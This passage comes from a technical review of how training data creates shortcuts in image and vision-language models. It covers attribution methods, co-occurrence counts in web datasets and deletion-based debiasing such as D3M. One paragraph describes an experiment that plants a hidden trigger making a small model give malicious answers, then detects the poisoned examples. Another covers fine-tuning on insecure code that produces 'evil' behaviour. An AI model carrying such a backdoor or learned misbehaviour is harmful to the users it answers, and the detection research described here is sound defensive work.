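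This is good evidence that the probe doesn't depend on any single animal. It is weaker evidence about the model, because Nolting and colleagues refitted only the probe and left the network unchanged, the opposite of what Konz and colleagues had done. A probe on the original DINOv3, before any fine-tuning on gorillas, separated the sexes about as well, so the gorilla photographs did not create the concept. DINOv3 must have first learned to represent these differences from images in its own training data, which the study did not trace.

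Nolting and colleagues then used heatmaps to see which parts of the images influenced the probe's output. Most of the relevance fell on the face and on anatomical regions associated with sex. In pictures of females nursing an infant, it often also fell on the infant, which the researchers call a "potential shortcut".

The cautious wording is appropriate. Only females nurse, so the cue is biologically plausible, and whether it is spurious depends on where the probe will be used. If the probe responds to any infant in the frame, it may mistake a male beside an infant for a female. The heatmaps can't show whether this happens, and Nolting and colleagues warn that maps for different test images often look much alike because the model represents the images so similarly. They don't report covering the infant to see whether the probe's answer changed. Even that test would only examine the probe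 for sex, not whether the model also uses infants to identify individual gorillas.

### Replacing the test example with a direction

A probe isn't the only source of a concept direction, and later work built such directions into the influence function itself. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, did this for language models. Their complaint about ordinary influence functions was that a single test example tends to bring up training examples with similar wording, even if the investigator cares about a broader behaviour. They therefore replaced the loss on the test example with the strength of a concept direction v in the activations a(x):

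$$I_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(x)\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

A positive score means that more weight on training example z strengthens the concept on input x. The formula in the paper omits the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of the scores. The method still needs test inputs, for which Kowal and colleagues used the model's answers that showed the behaviour most clearly. The direction can come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder.

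For their main test, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on datasets in which half of the examples were bad, such as insecure code or dangerous medical advice. Training on such data can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They ranked the examples by Concept Influence and by ordinary influence, retrained without the highest-ranked ones, and had another language model score how "evil" the answers were. Removing examples by Concept Influence reduced the unwanted behaviour more. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a worse model than training on the full dataset.

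The retraining makes this stronger evidence than a list of plausible examples. However, a distinct half of each dataset taught the bad behaviour, and the researchers had a direction for that behaviour in advance. Pasture photographs are ordinary, correctly labelled images, so they may be harder to single out. All the tests used text-only models, and Kowal and colleagues leave multimodal models to future work.

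They also tested a shortcut called Vector Filter, which skips the gradients and scores a training example by $v\cdot a(z)$, a measure of how strongly the example activates the concept. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence. On a dataset of human-written conversations, Vector Filter gave the best result of any method. Fine-tuning on all the data raised the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest gave a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions as well as one trained on everything.

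However, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples were wrong answers to school maths problems. These don't look "evil", so they don't activate the direction, but they can still contribute to the behaviour. For a vision model, the equivalent filter would find images that contain grass, but it could miss images that helped the model learn about grass without showing any.

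In a small additional experiment, Kowal and colleagues looked for a behaviour without specifying it in advance. They trained a 33-million-parameter model to give malicious responses whenever a hidden trigger appeared. They then compared the model's features before and after this training and used the new ones to rank the training examples. The ranking separated examples with the trigger from clean ones with an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.946, where 1 is perfect. The result is encouraging for finding unknown shortcuts, but the method requires a copy of the model from before it learned the behaviour. The trigger was also the same in every bad example, unlike grass, which varies between photographs.

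### Concepts in image generators

*Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) adapted TRAK to diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step. If a model draws Pikachu in pencil, ordinary attribution may return other pencil drawings, but the owner of Pikachu wants to know which images the model learned the character from.

At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise $\epsilon_\theta$ in the current picture $x_t$, given a prompt. Concept-TRAK isolates the character by comparing two predictions:

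$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t;\text{"pencil drawing of Pikachu"})-\epsilon_\theta(x_t;\text{"pencil drawing"})$$

The difference is the direction in which the word "Pikachu" changes the picture. The method builds a loss from this direction and uses the gradient of that loss in place of the test gradient in an influence function. It then scores each training image by how well the image's gradient aligns with the gradient of that loss. Other changes reduce the noise in the gradients, for example by scaling them to the same length at every step.

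To test the method, Park, Lai and colleagues trained one generator on coloured shapes and another on faces, each time leaving out one combination, such as red triangles. They then generated images and counted how many of the ten top-ranked training images had the concept in question. The table gives the average share for Concept-TRAK and for three methods that attribute the whole image:

| Generated images | Concept-TRAK | DAS | D-TRAK | TRAK |
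|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, combination in the training data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Shapes, new combination | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Faces, combination in the training data | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Faces, new combination | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Attributing concepts helps when a combination is not in the training data. For a red triangle, DAS and D-TRAK found only triangles, none of them red. When the training data contained the combination, similar-looking images usually had the right concept anyway, and DAS did slightly better than Concept-TRAK on faces.

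The researchers also taught Stable Diffusion a new word from a few example pictures, then tried to find those pictures among 100,000 others. On 48 samples, Concept-TRAK retrieved 95.5% of the example pictures in its top ten, compared with 4% for plain TRAK. Only the vector for the new word changed while the generator stayed frozen, so the result is weak evidence of how a model learns a concept during pretraining.

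None of these quantitative tests involved removing images and retraining. They count an image as correct if it shows the concept, so they can penalize a method for correctly tracing a shortcut. For example, if a model had learned to draw cows partly from images of empty pastures, a method that found those images would lose points. Park, Lai and colleagues consider the linear datamodeling score, the usual comparison with retrained models, inapplicable to concepts, so the field also lacks a standard way to check such results.

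### When the source is a group of images

If a model learns a concept from many images, a ranking of single images can be accurate without identifying any image worth removing. It may therefore be more useful to study groups of images, but adding up the influence scores of a group's images can badly misjudge the size of the group's effect. Koh and colleagues had found that these sums still ranked groups well in logistic regression, although their theoretical analysis showed that this need not hold in general.

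Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, found cases where it doesn't. They formed groups of similar training examples, retrained without each group and compared the results with the estimates. The models ranged from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image network. Summed influence scores had a strong rank correlation with retraining on handwritten digits but almost none in the harder cases, and summed TRAK and TracIn scores did about as well as summed influence. To improve on this, they added a second term:

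$$\hat I(G)=\frac{1}{n}\nabla f^{\top}u_G+\frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_G^{\top}H_f\,u_G$$

This formula estimates how the target f changes when group G is removed from the n training examples. The vector $u_G$ is the sum of $H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$ over the group, and $H_f$ is the Hessian of the target. The first term is the usual sum of influence scores. The second contains a contribution from every pair of examples, which is positive if both affect the target in similar ways. Adding this term gave the estimates the highest rank correlation in all six combinations of data and model, and raised it by 0.67 in one case.

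But a better ranking doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of the size of the effect. In the ten-photograph cow model, the usual estimate for removing four agreeing images was −0.144, while the exact change was −0.231. The new term adds 0.003, which makes the estimate slightly worse. The formula corrects for the curvature of the target but keeps the old estimate of how far the parameters move, which causes nearly all of the error in this model.

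It also matters which group is left out of training. To check another species, Nolting and colleagues probed for sex in videos of 13 polar bears. Two of the zoos had only females, so a probe could do well by recognising the enclosure. Leaving out one bear at a time doesn't expose this, because other females in front of the same background remain in the training set. The researchers therefore also left out whole zoos. The probe then reached an AUROC of 1.0, but on only two bears, and they consider this preliminary evidence.

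For polar bears, a list of zoos defines the groups, but for web images an investigator has to construct them. Kowal and colleagues constructed groups for text by clustering training examples with a sparse autoencoder. When they removed whole clusters, Concept Influence again worked better than ordinary influence. But a single concept may define the wrong group. For example, "images with grass" includes cows on pasture, which strengthen the shortcut, and empty meadows, which weaken it. Removing both could leave the model as dependent on grass as before.

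Heo and colleagues give a mathematical reason to keep these two kinds of image apart. In their analysis of classifiers, adding two similar images helps less than the sum of their separate effects if they have the same label, and more if their labels differ. A picture of an empty meadow may therefore be most useful in a dataset that also has cows in meadows. An investigator looking for the source of the cow shortcut should sort the images by both cue and answer, into cows on grass, cows elsewhere, grass without cows, and everything else.

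## Counting co-occurrences in web training data, 2024 onward

Once the training images are sorted by cue and answer, an investigator can count how often each pair occurs. If cows and grass appear together far more often than expected by chance, the dataset contains the correlation. Counting requires no gradients or retraining, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on the data relies on grass. Researchers have therefore compared counts from web datasets with models' mistakes.

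### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Wang and colleagues found that CLIP recognises ice bears better on snow than on grass, using a test set they built called CounterAnimal. They downloaded 300 to 800 photographs per animal from iNaturalist, a website for sharing wildlife observations, removed unclear pictures and labelled the backgrounds by hand. A CLIP model then sorted the photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. For each animal, the researchers kept the background on which the model did best (the "easy" group) and the one on which it did worst (the "hard" group), if the accuracies differed by more than five percentage points. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

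For this selection, Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million image-text pairs from the web. The model recognised 87.76% of vultures in the sky but 41.84% of those in trees. They then tested other models on the same photographs. In the table below, B, L and bigG are encoder sizes from smallest to largest, and the number after the slash is the width in pixels of the patches into which the encoder divides the image.

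| Model | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 (used for selection) | LAION-400M | 67.13 | 36.95 | 30.18 |
| CLIP B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.11 | 52.17 | 20.94 |
| CLIP B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.18 | 53.18 | 20.00 |
| CLIP B/16 | DFN-2B (filtered for quality) | 85.03 | 70.61 | 14.42 |
| CLIP L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.23 | 66.27 | 15.96 |
| CLIP bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.57 | 76.96 | 10.61 |
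| Classifier B/32 | ImageNet | 79.84 | 64.36 | 15.48 |
| Classifier B/16 | ImageNet | 84.97 | 74.98 | 9.99 |

The first row exaggerates the problem because the researchers chose the backgrounds using that model's mistakes. They didn't use the other CLIP models to choose them, so those models' drops are better evidence that CLIP models share these weaknesses. Some of each drop may be due to something other than the background, such as the animal's pose. A vulture in the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched.

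Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet classifiers are more robust to these cues than CLIP. This is true of the cues in CounterAnimal, but the team chose its photographs to expose CLIP's weaknesses. A test set built from an ImageNet classifier's mistakes might favour CLIP. The classifiers had also trained on exactly the 1,000 categories used in the test.

Larger CLIP encoders lost less accuracy when the background changed. Training on five times as much data from the same source made little difference, but training on data filtered for quality helped. Text-generating models were affected too. When LLaVA-1.5 chose from 20 possible answers, changing the background cut its accuracy by a quarter, from 40.06% to 30.09%.

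### Why contrastive training keeps the cue

Wang and colleagues also analysed a simplified version of CLIP mathematically. In their model, two hidden numbers generate each image and its caption, one for the animal and one for the background. The class y is +1 or −1. The animal's number varies around y with standard deviation σ. The background's number varies around μ or −μ with standard deviation τ, and its sign agrees with the class with probability p. For two linear encoders and a simplified contrastive loss, the error rate on images with the "wrong" background is at least about 1 − Φ(κ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

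$$\kappa=\frac{\sigma^2+2-2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)^2\sigma^2+(2\mu p-1)^2\tau^2}}$$

The bound becomes more accurate as the dataset grows. Suppose σ = 1, τ = 0.5, μ = 2 and p = 0.97, so the background is a stronger and less noisy signal than the animal. Then κ is −0.36, and the model misclassifies at least 64% of animals on the wrong background, which is worse than guessing between two classes. On the usual background, the matching formula gives an accuracy of at least 98%.

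This happens because the background in this model affects both the picture and the caption, so aligning the background across the two lowers the loss, as aligning the animal does. The theorem applies only when p is close to 1 and the background is a strong signal (μ of at least 1.5 in this example), and real encoders are not linear.

To test the theory, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of nine kinds of object. For each kind, 80% of the images had the same background colour. They then tested the model on new pairings of objects and colours. Fine-tuning with CLIP's contrastive loss gave no meaningful advantage over ordinary supervised fine-tuning, even when the captions named the background colour, which might be expected to help the model separate the object from its surroundings.

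Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, planted a shortcut in image-text data by adding matching, meaningless identifiers to images and their captions. They then fine-tuned CLIP and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. Both models mainly learned the identifiers and neglected much of what the captions described. Two methods for reducing shortcut learning helped only partially.

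Each photograph in the experiment had five captions, and Bleeker and colleagues attribute the result to the details those captions share. One caption may mention two boats and a red car, and another two boats and a car on a street. The shared details are the easiest way to match the image to either caption, so training does little to make the model retain "red" or "street". An identifier present in the image and all its captions is even easier to use. Grass is a less reliable cue than a planted identifier, so the experiment shows what contrastive training can do in an extreme case, not how much CLIP relies on ordinary backgrounds.

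### Larger models and larger datasets

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the largest comparison of newer models. It tests 194 publicly available encoders, including the SigLIP and SigLIP 2 families, on two datasets with known misleading cues. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blonde hair and the misleading cue is gender, since few blonde people in the dataset are men. In UrbanCars, the task is to tell city cars from country cars, and the misleading cues are the urban or rural background the car is pasted onto and a second object beside it, such as a traffic light or a cow.

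The number of parameters had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet. Its correlation with worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars, so larger models were no better at resisting the two spurious cues in UrbanCars at once. Training-set size was a better predictor of worst-group accuracy, with correlations of 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars. Its correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.59.

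This seems to contradict CounterAnimal, where larger models did better and more data made little difference. One explanation is that larger models get better at using context as well as at recognising objects. On UrbanCars images, accuracy correlated with model size at 0.52 when both cues agreed with the car and at 0.16 when both disagreed. Using a different set of prompts raised the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy from 0.05 to 0.19. Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. Scaling up lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 4.2 points on average, but it helped in 12 comparisons and hurt in 13, so the average is a poor guide to how a larger model will do.

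Sarridis and colleagues attribute a 25-point gap on UrbanCars to curation alone. Models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 54.1% for those trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B. But the two averages cover different models, and the paper that introduced DFNDR-2B also introduced the efficient MobileCLIP2 models. In the same results, DataComp-1B and the unfiltered pool of the same size both averaged 62.0%. Curation may well help, as it did on CounterAnimal, but this comparison doesn't show how much.

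Newer models were not reliably more robust. SigLIP 2 models averaged 60.1% on UrbanCars, compared with 67.9% for the older SigLIP. Three models with similar ImageNet accuracies, between 83.0% and 85.0%, had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

### Measuring co-occurrence in captions

The size and quality of a dataset are indirect clues to the correlations it contains. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures one directly, by comparing how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

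$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here p(a) is the share of captions that contain word a, and p(a,b) is the share that contain both words.

Suppose that in 1,000,000 captions, "cow" appears in 2,000 and "grass" in 20,000. If the words were unrelated, both would appear in about 1,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.02 = 40 captions. If they actually appear together in 600, 15 times as many, the PMI is log 15 ≈ 2.71, using natural logarithms. A PMI of zero means the words appear together as often as expected by chance, and a negative PMI means they appear together less often.

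The ratio is 15 in both directions, although the underlying percentages differ. About grass, 30% of captions with "cow" mention it, compared with 2% of all captions. About cows, 3% of captions with "grass" mention one, compared with 0.2% of all captions. Grass alone is weak evidence of a cow, since 97% of grass captions don't mention one. But when CLIP classifies an image as either "cow" or "camel", the weight of grass as evidence depends on how much more often it accompanies cows than camels. If only 0.2% of camel captions mention grass, its presence favours "cow" by 150 to 1.

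PMI is unreliable for rare words. If two words each appear in ten of the million captions and appear together in just one, the ratio is 10,000, higher than for almost any meaningful pair. Researchers therefore leave out rare words or add a small constant to the counts.

### Comparing the counts with accuracy

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, calculated pointwise mutual information (PMI) for pairs of words in LAION-400M. They used the 21,718 words that appeared more than 10,000 times, which form about 236 million possible pairs. They selected 200,000 pairs, each combining an ImageNet category with something else that can appear in a picture. They used a language model to write a caption for each pair and an image generator to produce a picture from it, then tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M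 could identify the ImageNet category.

The model did better when the two things often appeared together in captions. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of images with the lowest pointwise mutual information (PMI) than for the 5% with the highest. Since PMI adjusts for how common each word is, rare words alone don't explain the gap. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, presumably calculated from averages over images with similar PMI, because a single answer is only right or wrong. This correlation doesn't measure the share of the model's errors that co-occurrence explains.

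The image generator is a possible confounder because it may be bad at drawing unusual pairs, such as a muffin on a rifle. This would make them harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to CLIP's training data. Qu and Xie therefore also edited real photographs from ImageNet. They pasted a small picture of another object at a random position, covering at most a tenth of the photograph, and chose objects that differ in how often they appear with the photograph's category in LAION-400M. The correlation fell to 0.75, and the difference in accuracy fell to 10 points.

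They also trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 with an encoder trained on LAION-400M and tested it on questions about images. For each question, they averaged the PMI of all word pairs in the question and its correct answer.

| Test | Model | Correlation with PMI | Gap between highest and lowest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | CLIP (LAION-400M) | 0.97 | 14 points |
| Edited photographs | CLIP (LAION-400M) | 0.75 | 10 points |
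| TextVQA | LLaVA with LAION encoder | 0.70 | 15 points |
| VQAv2, open questions | LLaVA with LAION encoder | 0.62 | 15 points |
| TextVQA | LLaVA with OpenAI encoder | 0.76 | 10 points |
| VQAv2, open questions | LLaVA with OpenAI encoder | 0.73 | 13 points |

Editing the photographs changes only the model's input. The results are good evidence that an unusual pairing of objects can cause an error, but they don't prove that the co-occurrence counts in LAION-400M are the reason. Proving that would require changing how often the objects appear together in the training data and retraining the model.

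As the last two rows of the table show, LAION-400M's counts predicted the performance of OpenAI's encoder just as well, even though it did not train on that dataset. Qu and Xie suggest that web datasets contain similar combinations, which would let an auditor use public data to study a closed model. But LLaVA's language model has also read text in which common pairs appear together, and questions about unusual combinations may be harder, so the correlation can't separate these possible causes.

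Fine-tuning CLIP on edited photographs reduced the gap on new edited photographs from 10 points to 1, but barely changed the gap on generated images. The model may have learned to ignore small pasted objects without becoming less dependent on familiar combinations. Using a larger encoder narrowed the gap on generated images only slightly, from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

Frequent pairs can also cause errors. When the correct answer to a question was "yes", LLaVA answered "yes" more often if the words in the question had a high PMI. Qu and Xie interpret this as a bias towards "yes" whatever the image shows, although the result does not cover questions where the correct answer was "no". *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested the opposite case, using images that showed an object's usual context but not the object. A baseline model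 wrongly reported the object in 56% to 65% of them. The paper does not claim that co-occurrence is the only cause.

### What captions leave out

Caption writers don't name everything in a photograph. Suppose that 97% of the 2,000 cow photographs in the example above show grass, although only 600 captions mention it. Then 1,940 images contain both. If 100,000 of the million images show grass, 200 would be expected to contain both by chance, and the ratio is 9.7 instead of 15. Here the captions overstate the correlation, but they can also understate it. Writers may leave out grass because it's expected in a cow photograph, but mention a more surprising beach. Others write "pasture" or "meadow", which a count of "grass" misses. Qu and Xie acknowledge that they could not verify how well caption words represent the contents of the images.

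Some cues, such as watermarks, almost never appear in captions. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that pictures of cardboard boxes in LAION often carry watermarks. An auditor has to examine the images themselves to find such a cue.

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) counts co-occurrences with a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's activations for ImageNet pictures. GPT-4o named the latents from the images that activated them most. In one example, about 75% of ImageNet's pictures of the leatherback sea turtle show a beach, and only 15% were taken underwater.

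The method must distinguish the turtle's shell from the sand, since both are common in turtle pictures. For each latent, it masks the corresponding region of the image and measures how CLIP's similarity to the class name changes. It then keeps only that region and measures the similarity again. The alignment score is the average of two ratios:

$$A=\frac12\left(\frac{s(\text{whole image})}{s(\text{region masked})}+\frac{s(\text{region only})}{s(\text{whole image})}\right)$$

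where s is the similarity. (The full method averages each ratio over all images of the class.) Suppose the whole image has a similarity of 0.30 to "leatherback sea turtle". If it falls to 0.20 without the shell, and the shell alone gives 0.27, the shell scores (1.5 + 0.9)/2 = 1.2. If it falls only to 0.29 without the sand, and the sand alone gives 0.15, the sand scores about 0.77. Latents with unusually high scores count as part of the class, and the rest count as context. A context latent is a "bias concept" if its average activation in the class is more than one standard deviation above the mean for all the context latents.

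Because the method relies on CLIP for this decision, it is most likely to miss CLIP's strongest shortcuts. If CLIP had learned to recognise turtles by the sand, masking the sand would greatly lower the similarity, and the method might classify sand as part of the turtle. The threshold for bias concepts also compares latents within a single class, whereas PMI compares how often a pair occurs together with what chance predicts across the whole dataset. A background that is equally common in every class has a PMI of zero, but ConceptScope could still report it as a bias.

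Choi and Lim validated the latents on six datasets with labelled objects, textures, backgrounds, faces, emotions and actions. The latents' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.72. Captions written by two VLMs, LLaVA-NeXT and BLIP-2, scored 0.58 and 0.43. The comparison favours the latents somewhat, because they used labelled training images to choose the best latent and threshold for each property, while another language model judged the captions directly.

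ConceptScope was also tested on known biases. In each test, it retrieved the ten images it rated as showing a suspected cue most strongly, and its score was the share that actually contained the cue. ConceptScope and two earlier methods all scored 100% on CelebA and on Waterbirds, a dataset in which birds' backgrounds are misleading. On NICO++, a harder dataset, ConceptScope scored between 72.9% and 74.0%, compared with 60.0% to 66.7% for the best earlier method. In real-world image collections, it also found correlations that nobody had labelled, such as one between necklaces and mannequins.

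To see whether such correlations affect models, Choi and Lim divided ImageNet's test images by how strongly they showed the class and its bias concepts. The 34 classifiers they tested were most accurate when both were strong and least accurate when both were weak. This is consistent with the models using the bias concepts as cues, but images that show both weakly may also be harder for other reasons.

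ConceptScope needs images with class labels. Choi and Lim extended it to captioned photographs by using the objects mentioned in the captions as labels, and found that cats appeared indoors and birds near feeders. In a web dataset, this method would reveal grass even when no caption mentions it, but it would miss cows that no caption mentions, because its labels come from the captions. It would also miss anything that CLIP doesn't represent.

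Researchers can also add new labels to the images. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) does this for people, to audit bias in the dataset and its transfer to models. Any link between dataset bias and model bias depends on how researchers measure the model's bias, and *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) found that such measurements can be fragile. Changing the objects in the test images, but not the people's gender, moved Qwen2-VL from the least biased of the text-generating models to the second most biased.

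### Traces of the camera

Stojnić and colleagues studied cues that are invisible to people, the faint traces that cameras and image processing such as JPEG compression leave in pixels. About 40 million images in Re-LAION-2B, a cleaned version of a LAION dataset, have Exif tags, which record settings such as aperture and exposure time. The researchers grouped the captions into 6,238 topics and found that camera settings varied by topic. For instance, football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

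The researchers first tested how correlations between JPEG settings and classes affect ImageNet classifiers. They defined 22 combinations of JPEG settings, assigned one to each class, and recompressed between 0% and 100% of the training images with their class's combination and the rest with a random one. Stronger correlations raised accuracy on test images with the same pairing, but strong correlations lowered accuracy on ordinary test images. The models had learned to use compression as a shortcut. They also became better at detecting whether an image had been resized and which make of camera took it, although the researchers had linked only JPEG settings to the classes.

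The researchers selected three sets of 6.4 million image-caption pairs from Re-LAION-2B and trained a CLIP model from scratch on each. The sets differed in how strongly the caption's topic correlated with the camera settings, measured by Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The values were 0.396, 0.255 (the natural level) and 0.166.

One test measured each model's reliance on camera traces. Given a photograph, the model had to find another of the same subject taken with a different type of camera, such as a digital camera instead of a smartphone. In one version, the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the original photograph, and in the other they came from a different type. If a model succeeded 60% of the time in the first version and 75% in the second, camera traces would account for the 15-point difference. The gap between the two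 versions was consistently larger for models trained on the set with the strongest correlation, and tended to be smaller for those trained on the set with the weakest.

This experiment changed the correlation in the training data and measured the effect on contrastive models, so it gives stronger evidence that the data cause the shortcut than a comparison of counts with accuracy does. But the selection changed more than the correlation. To strengthen the correlation, the researchers kept only the 40 most common topics for each combination of camera settings, which may have left less variety in the pictures. Less variety could help explain why models trained on this set were also the worst at recognising objects, though it is less obvious why it would make them more sensitive to the camera.

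The researchers could count camera settings only because these images still had their Exif tags. If a website has stripped the tags, traces of the settings may remain in the pixels, but nothing in the file or its caption identifies them.

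## Deleting the traced images and retraining, 2024 onward

The strongest check on attribution scores is to delete the images they identify as the source of a shortcut and then retrain the model. This can also repair the model, which should rely less on the shortcut without the images that caused it.

The check needs a comparison because deleting images can change a model's errors for other reasons. It shrinks the dataset, and it may shift the balance between classes or remove wrong labels. An investigator who deletes 1,000 pasture photographs with harmful scores should also train one model without 1,000 random photographs and another without 1,000 random photographs of cows on grass. The second comparison is more demanding because it tests whether the scores add anything to knowing that an image shows a cow on grass. A deletion that changes nothing is hard to interpret. Konz and colleagues,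 for example, removed 10,000 images and could still read the images' concepts from the retrained networks.

### Deleting what hurts the worst group

*Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for repairing classifiers using TRAK scores. In one of its tasks, CelebA-Age, a classifier must tell whether the person in a photograph is young or old. The training set has about 40,000 pictures of young women and old men but only 10,000 of old women and young men, so a model can use gender as a cue for age.

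D3M first trains a classifier and measures its average loss $\ell_g$ on each group g, using a validation set with group labels. The training images don't need such labels. It then computes TRAK scores for every validation image and averages them within each group, which gives $\tau(g)_i$, the estimated benefit (or, if negative, harm) of training image i to group g. The next step combines these values into one score per training image:

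$$A_i=\frac{\sum_g e^{\beta\ell_g}\,\tau(g)_i}{\sum_g e^{\beta\ell_g}}$$

Groups with a higher loss get more weight. Jain and colleagues set β to 1, deleted every image with a negative score and trained again.

Suppose there are only two groups, cows on grass with a loss of 0.1 and cows elsewhere with a loss of 1.0. A pasture photograph that helps the first group by 0.02 and hurts the second by 0.03 scores −0.016, so D3M deletes it. A photograph that helps the first group by 0.04 and hurts the second by 0.01 scores +0.004, so D3M keeps it. With a very large β, only the group with the higher loss would affect the score, and D3M would delete both photographs.

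The deletion rule can remove too many images, because it computes all the scores on the full dataset, before any are deleted. In the earlier model with ten photographs, each of the nine agreeing images worsens the prediction for the cow on the beach, so all nine would have negative scores. Deleting all nine would move w from 0.8 to −1, and the model would treat the absence of grass as evidence of a cow. Deleting eight would bring w to 0. Real photographs are less alike, and on CelebA-Age the rule only slightly overestimated the best number to delete.

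The rule also depends on the sign of each score. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, argue that earlier work overlooked whether the sign of an example's score stays the same when researchers resample the dataset. Adding up individual scores also ignores interactions between examples, as *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) points out. Both problems can affect which images D3M chooses, but its reported accuracies are measured after retraining, so a bad estimate worsens the model without making the reported accuracy false.

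### Results on four datasets

Jain and colleagues tested D3M on two tasks using CelebA's face photographs, on Waterbirds, and on MultiNLI, a language task where negation words are the misleading cue. The image models were ResNet-18 classifiers. TRAK typically used 100 models, each trained on half the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
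|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| AUTO-D3M | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 61.0 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| DFR | Validation | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Group-balanced batches | Training and validation | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
| Equal-sized groups | Training and validation | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
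| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong. DFR refits the last layer on a balanced validation set. This helps it on Waterbirds, where the validation set has 133 images from the worst group and the training set has only 56. GroupDRO minimises the loss on the worst group during training. D3M was competitive with the methods that need group labels for the whole training set.

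On CelebA-Age, D3M deleted about 10,000 images, whereas balancing the groups by random deletion would take 30,000. (The paper also gives a ratio of 2.4, which would mean D3M deleted about 12,500.) D3M's deletions are still a fifth of the training set, so the result is consistent with the earlier finding that many images contribute to what a model learns. In the conference version, *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, D3M needed fewer deletions to improve worst-group accuracy than random deletion from either the whole dataset or the majority groups. This is good evidence that its scores reflect more than which group an image belongs to.

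D3M's scores partly reflect wrong labels. The types of image with the most negative scores included "young" people with grey hair and "old" people with bushy eyebrows, and many of these labels were mistaken. Deleting all images of the five worst types, without using scores for single images, raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%. Some of D3M's gain may therefore come from removing mislabeled images rather than from weakening the link between gender and age.

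The accuracies of the other groups suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Balanced accuracy, the average over the four groups, rose much less than worst-group accuracy did, from 77.96% to 81.05%, so the average for the three better groups must have fallen from about 85% to 83%. Cleaner labels alone should have helped those groups too, but a model that stops using gender will do worse on the people for whom gender was a reliable cue.

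### Finding the groups automatically

AUTO-D3M does not need group labels. For each validation image in a class, it lists the scores of all training images, then finds the direction in which these lists differ most, their top principal component. Predictions for cows on grass, for example, might depend on pasture photographs, while predictions for cows on beaches depend on other images. The method splits the class's validation images along this direction, putting 35% of them in the lower-performing group, and then applies D3M to the two groups.

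For MultiNLI, Jain and colleagues looked for a component that separated examples by negation and selected it themselves, so that result required knowing the cue. The method was less constrained on ImageNet, where they had no group labels. Its components separated tench, a kind of fish, with and without a person in the picture, and red wolves with and without a red coat. Worst-group accuracy for red wolves rose from 22.6% to 39.3% with automatic groups and to 52.4% with groups the researchers assigned by hand. For tench, it rose from 78.1% to 80.0% and 86.9%, respectively.

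The hand-labelled repair for red wolves lowered accuracy across ImageNet from 63.97% to 63.71%. That is 130 more errors on the 50,000 test images, while the model recognised only about nine more of the 50 red wolves. The drop may be random variation between training runs, but it shows why a developer should also check the classes she didn't try to repair.

All the models in these experiments were classifiers. Applying D3M to CLIP would run into the obstacles described earlier to attribution and retraining at web scale.

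### When the scores follow the shortcut

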